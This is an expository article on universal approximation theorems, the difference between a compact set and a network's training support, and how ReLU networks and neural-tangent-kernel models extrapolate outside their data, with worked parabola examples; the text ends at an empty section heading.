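# What universal approximation guarantees on a bounded region, and how neural networks behave outside their training data

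## How a network can fit an interval and fail outside it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The classic results on what such functions can represent are the universal approximation theorems, which date from the late 1980s. Roughly, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, some network approximates it there as closely as one likes. The theorems apply to a region fixed in advance, but a network in use may receive inputs unlike any of its examples. Its outputs for those inputs depend on its design and training.

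### Networks and training data

Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a neural network starting from a single neuron. A neuron takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a number $b$ called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function $\sigma$ to the total. Its output is $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $w$ is the list of weights. Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer. In a feedforward network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and a final weighted sum gives the result. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. For a fixed architecture (the number of layers, their width, and the activation function), each setting of the parameters gives a function. The architecture therefore defines a family of functions, and training selects one.

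The most important activation function here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0, x)$, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Its graph bends at zero, flat on the left and rising with slope 1 on the right. Some such bend is essential because, as Zhao (2026) shows in *From Approximation to Emergence*, any number of layers without a nonlinear activation combine into a single straight-line map.

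Each training example pairs an input with its correct output. The inputs are drawn from a probability distribution, called the training distribution, and the training support $S$ is the region of inputs that this distribution can produce. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average error on the examples. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines extrapolation as prediction on inputs outside $S$ and measures its quality by the average error over a distribution of such inputs. This definition includes predictions in a hole in the middle of the data, which would be called interpolation in everyday speech.

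For inputs that are lists of $n$ real numbers, a set $K$ is compact if it is bounded (has finite extent) and closed (contains its own edge). The interval from −3 to 3 with both endpoints is compact, but the whole number line is not, because it is unbounded. The interval from 0 to 1 without its endpoint 0 is not compact either. The missing endpoint matters because a function such as $1/x$ can be continuous on that interval and still grow without bound near 0, which no ReLU network can do. The uniform error between two functions over $K$ is the largest gap between them anywhere in $K$, so a single bad point is enough to make it large.

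### A parabola built by hand

Take $x^2$ on the interval from −3 to 3 as the function to match, and consider

$$f(x) = 9 - 5(x+3) + 2\sum_{k=-2}^{2}\mathrm{ReLU}(x-k).$$

Anyone can work out this network's weights by hand, without training. Its output $f$ is 9 at $x = -3$ and falls with slope −5 to 4 at $x = -2$. There the first hinge switches on and adds 2 to the slope, so $f$ falls with slope −3 to 1 at $x = -1$, where the next hinge adds another 2. Each later hinge also adds 2, so the slopes are −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 and the values at the whole numbers from −3 to 3 are 9, 4, 1, 0, 1, 4, 9. These are exactly the squares, because consecutive squares differ by odd numbers, and consecutive odd numbers differ by 2.

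The same recipe works for any continuous line made of straight pieces. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of networks with hand-set weights, gives the general version, which starts with a height and slope and adds one ReLU at each breakpoint, weighted by the change in slope there. The straight term $-5(x+3)$ contains no ReLU, but two more units can supply it, since $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. A line of $n$ pieces therefore takes $n+1$ hidden units, which is seven in this case. Six would be enough here, because one breakpoint is at zero and two of the seven units compute the same thing. The function $f$ is therefore an ordinary MLP with one hidden layer.

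Between whole numbers, $f$ is straight and the parabola lies below it. From $k$ to $k+1$ the gap is $(x-k)(k+1-x)$. This is largest halfway, at 0.25, which is therefore the uniform error over the whole interval. At $x = 2.5$, for example, $f$ gives 6.5 and the true value is 6.25. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) uses a general bound that gives the same figure. When straight pieces join points of a curve spaced $h$ apart, the gap is at most $h^2/8$ times the largest second derivative. For $x^2$ the second derivative is 2, and here $h = 1$, so the bound is 0.25. Since $f$ is never below the parabola, lowering $f$ by 0.125 would halve the worst gap to 0.125, the smallest possible with six equal pieces.

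To the right of $x = 2$ all five hinges are on, so the slope stays at $-5 + 5 \times 2 = 5$. The line meets the parabola at $x = 3$ and beyond that falls below it by $(x-2)(x-3)$. At $x = 4$ the shortfall is 2, eight times the worst error inside the interval. At $x = 6$ the network gives 24 where the true value is 36, and at $x = 100$ it gives 494 where the true value is 10,000. The errors are the same at the corresponding negative values of $x$.

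Rocha and colleagues point out that networks in general use the same operation to produce an output far from the data as they do among the data. Here, too, the sum that yields 494 has the same form as the sum that yields 9, and a user who saw only the 494 would have no reason to doubt it.

### What a finer grid changes

A natural remedy is to use more hinges, spaced more closely. With spacing $h$, each hinge adds $2h$ to the slope. The last piece joins the points on the parabola at $3-h$ and $3$, so its slope is $6-h$.

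| Spacing of the points | Straight pieces | Uniform error from −3 to 3 | Slope beyond 3 | Value at 6 | Value at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.25 | 5 | 24 | 494 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 0.0025 | 5.9 | 26.7 | 581.3 |
| 0.01 | 600 | 0.000025 | 5.99 | 26.97 | 590.03 |
| Limit as the spacing shrinks | no bound | 0 | 6 | 27 | 591 |
| True function $x^2$ | – | – | – | 36 | 10,000 |

Using a hundred times as many pieces reduces the error inside the interval by a factor of ten thousand, but the value at 100 only rises from 494 to 590. To the right of the interval, the closest this construction can get to the parabola is the tangent at $x = 3$, the line $6x - 9$, which falls further below the parabola as $x$ grows. So a user could test the network with the most pieces at any number of points between −3 and 3, find it accurate to four decimal places, and learn nothing about its error at 100.

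### One fit with many continuations

The slope beyond the interval need not be 5. Adding a term $c \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x-3)$ to $f$ leaves the network's values and errors on the interval unchanged, because the term is zero up to $x = 3$. Beyond 3, the slope becomes $5 + c$, and $c$ can be any number. With $c = 4$, the network gives the correct 36 at $x = 6$, but 882 at $x = 100$. With $c = 98$, it gives exactly 10,000 at $x = 100$, but 318 at $x = 6$. With $c = -5$, it stays at 9 for all $x$ beyond 3. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) describes a piecewise linear function by listing its breakpoints and then, as separate entries, the slopes of its leftmost and rightmost pieces, which makes this freedom visible.

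No example from the interval can distinguish these networks, so if training produces one rather than another, something other than the fit to the data must determine which. Inductive bias is whatever in the architecture and training makes one solution more likely than another that fits the data equally well. The person who wrote down the hand-built network's weights chose $c = 0$, whereas the solution a trained network reaches depends on things such as the starting values of its parameters and the path that gradient descent takes from them. Xu and colleagues write that training by gradient descent constrains how networks behave outside their data, even though networks flexible enough to approximate anything might seem free to behave arbitrarily there.

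How well a network does outside the interval also depends on its architecture. If the activation function squared its input, a single neuron with weight 1 and bias 0 would compute $x^2$ exactly, at 100 as well as at 2. The function $f$ fails because it is made of straight pieces and its target is curved, so a different pairing of network and target could do much better.

### Three places where an input can lie

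The limit at 3 in the example comes from the training data, not from the approximation theorem. Whoever applies the theorem chooses the compact set $K$, which can be any size as long as it is closed and bounded. The training support $S$ depends on where the training inputs come from. If someone applies the theorem to $x^2$ on $K$ from −10 to 10, but the training inputs all come from $S$ between −3 and 3, an input can lie inside $S$, inside $K$ but outside $S$, or outside $K$.

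An input such as 2.5 lies inside the training support, where a good network exists and training on the examples favours it, so one should expect accuracy there. That accuracy is not guaranteed, because training lowers an average error, while the theorem concerns the uniform error. Zhao warns that a function can fit well on average and still behave poorly where the data have negligible probability. For example, if the inputs are spread evenly from −3 to 3, the average squared error of the parabola network $f$ is about 0.033. Three more ReLU units can add a spike of height 10 at $x = 1$, on a base one thousandth of a unit wide. The average rises only to about 0.039, but the uniform error rises from 0.25 to 10, and a thousand random examples would most likely miss the spike. Low probability can also blur the edge of the support. A normal distribution can produce any number, so its support is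 the whole line, but in practice it yields almost no examples far from its centre.

At $x = 6$ the input lies inside the compact set but outside the support. By the theorem, some network comes close to $x^2$ everywhere from −10 to 10, including at 6, but nothing in the data favors that network during training. The network with $c = 0$ returns 24 and the one with $c = 4$ returns 36, yet both fit the examples equally well. The same can happen in a gap. If the examples came only from the stretches −3 to −1 and 1 to 3, a network could fit them and still return 1 everywhere between −1 and 1, including at $x = 0$, where the true value is 0. With many inputs, gaps take the form of missing combinations. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A photograph of a camel on a lawn is then outside the support, even though every part of it may be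 familiar. It is still inside the compact set, because the images of a given size with pixel values from 0 to 1 form a closed, bounded region.

An input of 100 lies outside the compact set $K$, so neither the theorem nor the training data constrains the network's output there. Applying the theorem to a larger $K$, such as the interval from −200 to 200, guarantees that a network accurate at 100 exists, but it adds no training examples near 100. No ReLU network can approximate $x^2$ on the whole real line, because the network's outermost pieces are straight lines and $x^2$ eventually grows faster than any straight line.

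Some writers confuse $K$ with $S$. The blog post *Failure of neural networks out of training bounds* (pvonglehn, 2020) shows a network trained on the parabola going wrong beyond its data, and treats the compact set as the range of the training inputs. Rocha and colleagues likewise go straight from the theorem's guarantee within $K$ to the lack of data outside it. The distinction affects how one explains an error at $x = 6$. If $K$ is taken to end where the data end, the error looks like a limit on what networks can represent. But when $K$ extends to 10, a suitable network exists, and the problem is that the examples don't single it out.

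The same division is relevant to systems that act, such as game-playing programs and robot controllers, because they are functions from observations to actions that are trained on some inputs and then used on others. Some of these systems stay competent on the new inputs but pursue a goal other than the intended one, a failure called goal misgeneralization. It is an open question how much of this failure the gap between fitting and extrapolating can explain.

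## Proofs about what a network can represent

The parabola network fits its curve between −3 and 3 because its weights suit that curve and that interval. Universal approximation theorems show that a network with suitable weights exists for every continuous function and every compact set. Their proofs use compactness at several steps, and without it the conclusion is false even for a function as simple as $\sin(x)$.

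### The theorem

Write $f$ for a target function and $N$ for a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons,

$$N(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

Let the activation function $\sigma$ be continuous and not a polynomial. Then for every compact set $K$ in $\mathbb{R}^n$, every continuous function $f$ on $K$ and every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there exist a number of neurons $m$ and a choice of parameters such that $|N(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon$ at every $x$ in $K$.

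The network is chosen after the region, the target and the tolerance are fixed, so it may depend on all three. As Zhao points out, the theorem does not guarantee that one $m$ works for every target. It also does not guarantee that one network works for every region.

George Cybenko proved a version of the universal approximation theorem in 1989 for continuous sigmoidal activations, which tend to 0 as the input goes to minus infinity and to 1 as it goes to plus infinity. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, state his result for the unit cube and note that it carries over to other compact sets. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a different proof, also in 1989. In 1993 Moshe Leshno, Vladimir Lin, Allan Pinkus and Shimon Schocken showed that any non-polynomial activation works.

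Polynomials have to be excluded because if $\sigma$ is a polynomial of degree $d$, then $N$ is a polynomial of degree at most $d$, however many neurons it has. For example, a network with one hidden layer and the squaring activation can only compute quadratics, so it cannot come close to $x^3$ on the interval from −3 to 3. *Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025) adds that this restriction applies to shallow networks, and that deep, narrow ones can be universal even with polynomial activations.

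### Where the proof uses compactness

Sutherland's simplest proof approximates a function $f$ on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds $M$ in size. It uses threshold neurons, which output 0 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise. To keep the error within $\varepsilon$, the proof divides the interval into cells of length at most $\varepsilon/M$. The first neuron sets the starting height $f(0)$. Each later neuron switches on at the left edge of a cell and adds the change in $f$ since the previous edge. Across each cell, the network outputs the value of $f$ at the left edge, and $f$ differs from that value by at most $M \times \varepsilon/M = \varepsilon$. A slope limit of 6 and a tolerance of 0.01 require 600 neurons in this construction. Steep sigmoids can replace the threshold neurons, and ReLU networks can approximate $f$ with ramps instead of steps.

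Some continuous functions have no slope limit, such as the square root, which is infinitely steep at 0. Compactness replaces the slope limit, because a continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous: for each $\varepsilon$, a single cell length $\delta$ keeps the change within every cell below $\varepsilon$. Compactness also keeps the number of cells finite. On the whole line, no single cell length works for $x^2$. To keep its change below 0.01, a cell near $x = 1{,}000$ can be only about 0.000005 long, and cells further out must be shorter still. A single length works for $\sin(x)$, which is uniformly continuous on the line, but covering the line would take infinitely many cells, as it would for $x^2$.

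For several inputs, Sutherland gives a proof that starts from sums of exponentials $e^{w \cdot x}$. Since $e^{w \cdot x}e^{v \cdot x} = e^{(w+v)\cdot x}$, adding or multiplying two such sums gives another sum of the same kind. For any two different points, the family also contains a function that takes different values there. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a family with these properties can uniformly approximate every continuous function on a compact set $K$. The proof then replaces each exponential by a small network, which only has to approximate a function of one variable because $e^{w \cdot x}$ depends only on the number $w \cdot x$. Since $K$ is bounded, $w \cdot x$ stays within a bounded interval, and the approximation only has to hold there.

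Cybenko argued by contradiction, assuming that networks could not come close to some continuous function on the cube. The Hahn–Banach and Riesz representation theorems from functional analysis then imply that positive and negative weight can be spread over the cube, not zero everywhere, so that the weighted total of every possible neuron is zero. Sharpening the sigmoids into steps shows that the total weight on any part of the cube cut off by a plane is also zero. This forces the weight to be zero everywhere, a contradiction. Bandeira and colleagues stress that such a proof gives neither the network's weights nor the number of neurons.

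That number can be enormous. In $n$ dimensions, a grid of cells with side $\delta$ has about $(1/\delta)^n$ cells in the unit cube, and Bandeira and colleagues report that no method avoids exponential growth in $n$ for the usual classes of smooth functions. Functions with extra structure need fewer neurons. For a class that Andrew Barron defined through Fourier transforms, $m$ neurons suffice for an error of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, though this is an average error, not a uniform one. Depth can also reduce the number of neurons. A shallow network needs exponentially many to approximate the product $x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n$, while a deep one needs a number proportional to $n$. Sutherland remarks that decision trees are universal approximators too, though people rarely make such grand claims about them.

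### Why the guarantee fails on the whole line

In a ReLU network $N$ with one input and any depth, each neuron receives a weighted sum of functions with finitely many straight pieces. Applying ReLU adds at most one breakpoint per piece, where the sum crosses zero. The network's output therefore has finitely many breakpoints, and to the right of the last one $N(x) = ax + b$ for some fixed $a$ and $b$.

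Suppose the target is $\sin(x)$ and the network is a ReLU network, which equals $ax + b$ for all large enough $x$. If $a$ is not zero, the network's output grows without bound while the sine stays between −1 and 1, so the error is unbounded. If $a$ is zero, the network returns the constant $b$ while the sine keeps reaching both 1 and −1, and at one of these the error is $1 + |b|$, which is at least 1. Therefore no ReLU network achieves a uniform error below 1 on the whole line. The network that always returns 0 has a uniform error of exactly 1, so by this measure no larger or better-trained network improves on it.

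For $x^2$, which outgrows every straight line, the uniform error of any ReLU network is infinite.

Neither argument contradicts the theorem, because a larger $K$ requires a larger network. The interval from $-100\pi$ to $100\pi$ contains 200 peaks and troughs of the sine. A network with error below 1 must be positive at each peak and negative at each trough, so it crosses zero at least 199 times. No straight piece can contain two of these crossings, because it would then be zero at the peak or trough between them. The network therefore needs at least 199 pieces. An interval ten times as long needs about ten times as many, and no finite number is enough for every interval.

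Van Nuland (2023), in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, calls it a common misconception that networks can uniformly approximate every continuous function on $\mathbb{R}^n$, and gives $\sin(x)$ and $e^x$ as counterexamples. An activation function designed for the target is an exception. For example, a single neuron with sine as its activation reproduces $\sin(x)$ everywhere. Networks with activations such as tanh, which level off at both ends, do no better than ReLU networks at approximating $\sin(x)$, because their output also levels off and the constant-$b$ argument applies in the limit.

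### Theorems for unbounded domains

Van Nuland then asked which functions networks can approximate closely at every input at once. The first result covers all continuous functions that vanish at infinity, meaning their values shrink to zero as the input moves away in any direction. One hidden layer is enough, with any continuous nonlinear activation that approaches a straight line at each end, such as ReLU or tanh.

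With one input this is easy to see, because the target is smaller than $\varepsilon$ beyond some distance, so a ReLU network can approximate it up to there, then come down to zero and stay flat. With two inputs the result is more surprising. A neuron's output does not change when the input moves at right angles to its weights $w$, so its graph is a ridge or a step that runs on forever, and no sum of these vanishes at infinity unless it is zero everywhere. The proof works around this with narrow ridges that all pass through the origin. For example, 1,000 ridges, each 0.001 high and turned through evenly spaced angles, all overlap at the origin and add up to 1. Far away they have fanned out, so a point lies on at most one of them and the sum is at most 0.001. The ridges still reach to infinity, but using more of them makes each one lower, and the uniform error over the whole plane tends to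 zero. Bumps of this kind then serve as building blocks for other functions.

This theorem bounds the error at every input, whereas the version for compact sets bounds it only within the chosen set. However, it requires a target function that approaches zero far from the origin. For example, suppose the target equals $x^2$ from −3 to 3, then falls to zero by −4 and 4 and stays there. Some network is close to this function on the entire line, so at $x = 6$ it returns roughly 0, while $x^2$ is 36.

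For bounded activations with a limit at each end, van Nuland completely describes the functions that networks can approximate. If the two limits differ, as they do for tanh, networks with two or more hidden layers can approximate exactly those functions that sums of products of terms $\tanh(a \cdot x)$ can approximate. Each such term approaches a constant along any straight line, so every approximable function does too. With one input, these are the continuous functions that level off at both ends. A similar argument shows that ReLU networks with one input can approximate exactly the continuous functions that approach a straight line at each end. Two networks that both stay within a finite distance of the same target must have the same outer slopes, and subtracting the outer lines from the target leaves a function that vanishes at infinity.

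Depth also matters more on the whole space than on a compact set, where one hidden layer can approximate anything that two can. Van Nuland shows that this fails on $\mathbb{R}^n$ when $n \geq 2$ and the activation has different limits at $-\infty$ and $+\infty$. For any distance $d$, some networks with two hidden layers differ from every network with one hidden layer by more than $d$ at some input. One example is a smoothed version of the logical AND.

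Other theorems bring targets such as $x^2$ within reach on unbounded domains by making distant errors count for less. One way is to average. Kratsios (2020), in *The Universal Approximation Property*, gives the general form of the average error,

$$\left(\int |N(x) - f(x)|^p \, d\mu(x)\right)^{1/p},$$

where the measure $\mu$ fixes how much each region counts and $p$ is at least 1. Let $\mu$ be a standard normal distribution and $p = 2$, and take the parabola network with six pieces. Inputs between −3 and 3 contribute about 0.033 to its average squared error. Inputs beyond 3 in either direction contribute only about 0.0013, although the error there grows without limit, because such inputs are so rare. Placing more hinges, more closely and further out, brings both figures as near to zero as one likes.

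Guarantees on average error can also cover targets with jumps. If a target jumps from 0 to 1, every continuous network has a uniform error of at least 1/2 near the jump, but a steep ramp is wrong only on a short stretch that adds little to the average. However, an average-error guarantee doesn't constrain the network where $\mu$ is zero. If $\mu$ is the training distribution, two networks that differ only outside the training support $S$ are at distance zero from each other, so the guarantee again covers only $S$. *Operator Surrogates* (Schwab, Westermann and Zech, 2026) describes a similar trade-off for networks whose inputs are functions, such as a diffusion coefficient that varies from place to place. Early theorems in that field gave worst-case accuracy on compact sets of inputs, and later ones relaxed compactness and gave average accuracy.

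Some theorems state that networks are dense in the continuous functions on all of $\mathbb{R}^n$, but under the distance these theorems use, this amounts to the ordinary theorem on compact sets. Kratsios writes out that distance. If $s_k$ is the largest gap between two functions on the box from $-k$ to $k$, the distance between them is the sum of $2^{-k} s_k/(1+s_k)$ over all positive whole numbers $k$. Since $s_k/(1+s_k)$ is always below 1, all the boxes after the tenth together add at most $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. Two functions that agree from −10 to 10 therefore count as nearly identical even if they differ by a million at 11.

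A third option is to divide the error at each input by a weight that grows with distance from zero and take the largest quotient. Suppose a network follows $x^2$ closely from −100 to 100 and continues along the tangents at those endpoints, and let the weight be $1 + |x|^3$. At $x = 1{,}000$ the network is wrong by 810,000, but the quotient is only about 0.0008, and it stays below 0.01 everywhere beyond 100. A weighted guarantee with tolerance $\varepsilon$ limits the error at every input to $\varepsilon$ times the weight. The version for compact sets doesn't limit the error outside the set, and van Nuland observes that it allows errors that grow exponentially with the size of the input, or faster.

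Schmocker and Teichmann (2026), in *Weighted Universal Approximation of Differentiable Maps on Infinite-Dimensional Manifolds*, prove weighted theorems that cover the target function's derivatives as well as its values. Their work is motivated by random processes, whose paths usually do not stay inside any one compact set. They stress that even on the real line, a global theorem of this kind is fundamentally different from the classical one, and its proof needs conditions on the Fourier transform of the activation function.

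Kratsios also shows that a modified feedforward architecture can uniformly approximate any continuous function whose growth is not pathological, over the whole input space and without discounting any errors. This is consistent with the impossibility result for $x^2$, which concerns ordinary ReLU networks.

### Networks that fit the data and do anything elsewhere

The theorem for compact sets also implies that a network can be accurate on the training support and wrong elsewhere. Let $S$ be the training support, assumed compact, and let $T$ be any compact set of inputs disjoint from $S$. Let $f$ be the correct function on $S$, and let $g$ be any continuous function on $T$, however wrong. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a network within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ on all of $S$ and within $\varepsilon$ of $g$ on all of $T$.

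The proof has three steps. First, define a function on $S \cup T$ that equals $f$ on $S$ and $g$ on $T$. It is continuous because two compact sets that do not overlap lie a positive distance apart, so no sequence of points in one can approach a point in the other. Second, extend this function to a continuous function $h$ on all of $\mathbb{R}^n$, which is possible by Tietze's extension theorem because $S \cup T$ is closed. Third, choose a closed, bounded box $K$ that contains both sets, and apply the universal approximation theorem to $h$ on $K$ with tolerance $\varepsilon$. The resulting network is within $\varepsilon$ of $h$ on $K$, and therefore within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ on $S$ and of $g$ on $T$.

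For the parabola the construction takes only two more neurons. Call the hand-built network $P$ and let $T$ be the interval from 5 to 7. The network

$$P(x) - 509.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3) + 504.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-5)$$

has exactly the same values as $P$ from −3 to 3, then drops steeply, and returns −1,000 at every point of $T$. With more hinges it could trace any continuous curve there instead, to any accuracy.

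Sutherland proves a special case that matters for classifiers, in which the network has to exceed some number $a$ on one set and stay below $-a$ on the other. The joining function can then be written down explicitly. If $\rho_S(x)$ and $\rho_T(x)$ are the distances from $x$ to the two sets, then

$$h(x) = 2a\,\frac{\rho_T(x) - \rho_S(x)}{\rho_T(x) + \rho_S(x)}$$

equals $2a$ on $S$ and $-2a$ on $T$, and any network within less than $a$ of it separates the sets. Finite sets are compact, so the result applies to any list of distinct inputs with any assignment of two labels. Sutherland concludes that no learning method can promise, for a universal class of classifiers, that a fixed number of examples will be enough whatever the data distribution.

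If $g$ is the correct function on $T$, the same argument yields a network that fits the data and is also correct on $T$. The theorem does not determine whether training produces this network or the one that fits the data but is wrong on $T$.

This freedom holds only on compact sets $T$, since far enough out a ReLU network must follow straight lines. The sets must also be apart, and the closer they are, the steeper the network must be between them. In the example, the output falls from 9 to −1,000 over a distance of 2, a slope of −504.5. If the network's slope stayed below 10 in size, its output at a distance of 0.1 from a training input could differ from its output at that input by at most 1. A limit on steepness therefore rules out large errors close to the data but allows them further away. The universal approximation theorem imposes no such limit, and Sutherland points out that the standard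 grid construction for several inputs uses very large weights and gives very steep functions.

### Choosing a larger region, and inputs that are bounded anyway

Choosing $K$ large enough to hold every input the system will ever receive helps only if the training data cover $K$. Enlarging $K$ adds no training examples, and the two-set construction still works inside it. If the training support leaves out any closed ball within $K$, that ball can serve as $T$, and a network can fit every training input and still behave arbitrarily in the ball.

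If the slopes of the target and the network are limited, one can calculate how many examples are needed to cover $K$ for a given accuracy. Suppose neither slope exceeds $L$, the network is right at every example, and every input in $K$ lies within a distance $\delta$ of some example. Then the error anywhere in $K$ is at most $2L\delta$, because the target and the network can each change by at most $L\delta$ between the example and the input. With one input between 0 and 1, as Bandeira and colleagues calculate, 100 examples are enough for a spacing of 0.01. With five such inputs, the same spacing takes $10^{10}$ examples. Doubling the width of $K$ in every direction at the same spacing multiplies the number of examples by 32 for five inputs, and by more than $10^{30}$ for a hundred.

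A second reply is that real inputs are bounded anyway. For instance, greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels lie in a compact box with 784 dimensions. The impossibility results for the whole line do not apply there, and if the correct output depends continuously on the pixels, some network is accurate on every image in the box. However, the training support fills very little of the box. If every training image has a black pixel in the top left corner, the support lies in one face of the box and has zero volume. Adding $c$ times the value of that pixel to a network's output, for any $c$, would then not change its output on any training image. Even if each pixel ranged freely over nine tenths of its scale, the support would fill only $0.9^{784}$ of the box, or about $10^{-36}$.

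Volume overstates the practical problem, however, because nearly all of the box consists of static that nobody will ever submit, and errors there do no harm. Errors matter on ordinary images that the training source does not produce, such as the camel on a lawn. These images also occupy hardly any volume, but people do take such photographs, and bounding the pixel values does not bring them into the training support.

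Digital text is an even simpler case. Sutherland gives the example of predicting the next bit of a very intelligent person's reply to a text of at most 128,000 bytes. There are only finitely many such texts, so every set of them is compact and every function on them is continuous. Threshold networks with one hidden layer can represent any yes-or-no function of a fixed number of bits exactly, although the width they need grows exponentially with that number. So some network predicts every such bit correctly. There are also networks that are right on every text the training source can produce and give any answers we choose on all other texts.

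## Proofs about what training selects outside the data

The parabola network can fit its data with any slope beyond $x = 3$, so something about training other than the fit must determine the slope. For infinitely wide networks, an exact formula gives the output after training, both among the data and far from them.

### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose a network with output $f(x)$ trains on squared error. One step of gradient descent on the example $(x_i, y_i)$ changes each parameter in proportion to the error $f(x_i) - y_i$ and to the derivative of $f(x_i)$ with respect to that parameter. The same parameters also determine the output at every other input $x$, which therefore changes by about

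$$-\eta\,\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)\,K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x, x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the sum runs over all parameters $\theta_p$. The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the inner product of the gradient at $x$ and the gradient at $x'$. It measures how strongly a correction at one input carries over to another. For example, if $K(x, x_i) = 5$, the step size is 0.01 and the output at $x_i$ is too low by 1, the step raises the output at $x$ by about 0.05.

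In an ordinary network, $K$ changes as the parameters change. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) and proved that, with suitably scaled random starting weights, the kernel of an infinitely wide network depends only on the architecture and stays constant during training. Roughly, so many neurons contribute to the output that each parameter hardly has to change. *Neural Tangents* (2019) describes the same limit in terms of the parameters. A wide network's output stays close to its first-order Taylor series around the parameters' starting values.

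With a constant kernel, squared error and infinitesimally small steps, training becomes a linear problem. Averaged over the random starting weights, the fully trained network's output is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,K(x, x_i),$$

where the coefficients $c_i$ solve the $n$ linear equations $f(x_i) = y_i$. A prediction is therefore a weighted sum of kernel values at the training points. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a sufficiently wide, fully trained ReLU network matches this kind of kernel prediction at any given input.

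Xu and colleagues call these conditions the NTK regime and describe the same solution in a second way. The kernel corresponds to an infinite list of features of the input, and the network's output is a weighted sum of these features. Among all weightings that fit the data, training selects the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. This selection rule is the exact form of the inductive bias in this regime.

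### The slope that the kernel selects for the parabola

Take a two-layer ReLU network, which has one hidden layer, with a single input. Let its starting weights be standard normal, and treat each bias as a weight on an extra input fixed at 1. The kernel then works out as

$$K(x, x') = (1 + xx')\left(1 - \frac{|\arctan x - \arctan x'|}{\pi}\right) + \frac{|x - x'|}{2\pi}.$$

Suppose the training examples are the squares of the seven whole numbers from −3 to 3. Solving the seven equations gives a function that passes through all seven points and is wrong by at most 0.25 halfway between them, much like the hand-built network. For $x \geq 3$ it equals

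$$f(x) = 3.308\,x - 0.767 - 0.488\,\arctan(1/x).$$

At $x = 6$ this gives 19.0 and at $x = 100$ it gives 330, both further below the parabola than the hand-built network's 24 and 494. The kernel selects a slope of about 3.3, compared with 5 on the hand-built network's last piece, because every other continuation that fits the seven points has a larger norm. The same criterion rules out the network from the two-set construction that fits the data and returns −1,000 from 5 to 7, where the trained network's average output lies between 15.7 and 22.3.

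### Straight lines along every ray

The term with the arctangent in this formula is 0.16 at $x = 3$ and 0.005 at $x = 100$, so the output is almost exactly a straight line. Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues generalizes this to any number of inputs and any training set. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, and let the input move outwards along the ray $tv$ from the origin. For a two-layer ReLU network trained in the NTK regime, there is a constant $\beta_v$ such that, for every $h > 0$,

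$$\frac{f(tv + hv) - f(tv)}{h} \to \beta_v \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

and the difference from $\beta_v$ shrinks at a rate of $O(1/t)$. Halving the tolerance on the slope therefore requires at most about twice the distance. The slope $\beta_v$ depends on the training data and can differ between directions.

The proof depends on which neurons are switched on. At distance $t$ along the ray, a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ receives $t\,(w \cdot v) + b$. When $t$ is large, the bias hardly matters, and the sign of $w \cdot v$ determines whether the neuron is on. Only neurons whose $w \cdot v$ is small compared with the bias still switch beyond distance $t$, and their share shrinks like $1/t$. In the parabola example, about 10% of the neurons switch to the right of $x = 3$, but only 0.3% switch to the right of $x = 100$. Once the neurons stop switching, each contributes a straight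 line or nothing, so their sum is also a straight line.

Every finite ReLU network eventually becomes linear because it has finitely many pieces. But having finitely many pieces does not determine where the last breakpoint lies or how the final slope relates to the training data. The last breakpoint could be at $x = 4$ or at a million, and before it the network can follow any continuous curve. Xu and colleagues show how quickly the slope settles and which training solution determines it. The argument from counting pieces also does not cover infinitely wide networks, whose output need not be piecewise linear, as the arctangent in the parabola example shows. Theorem 1 gives a rate but leaves its constants unspecified, so it does not fix the distance at which the output is nearly straight. The evidence that the output often becomes nearly straight close to the data comes from experiments.

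Such a network can therefore be right far from the data only if the target is nearly linear along rays. This rules out quadratics, cosines and square roots. The function $|x_1| + |x_2|$ meets the condition because it is linear along every ray, though its slope varies with direction.

Theorem 1 covers inputs that move away from the origin, but an input can also lie outside the training support when it is near the origin and the data are far away. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025), a single-author preprint, moves the training set infinitely far away in one direction and evaluates the same kind of network near zero. According to its main theorem, the prediction there is quadratic. The one-input kernel partly supports this. A training point far to the left contributes in proportion to $1 - \pi x + 2x\arctan x$, and $2x\arctan x$ is nearly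 $2x^2$ close to zero. Kim's theorem also requires every derivative beyond the second to vanish, but the fourth derivative of this expression does not, so the prediction can only be approximately quadratic close to the origin. The straight-line extrapolation result therefore depends on distance from the origin, and a gap in the middle of the data needs separate treatment.

### When the straight line is correct

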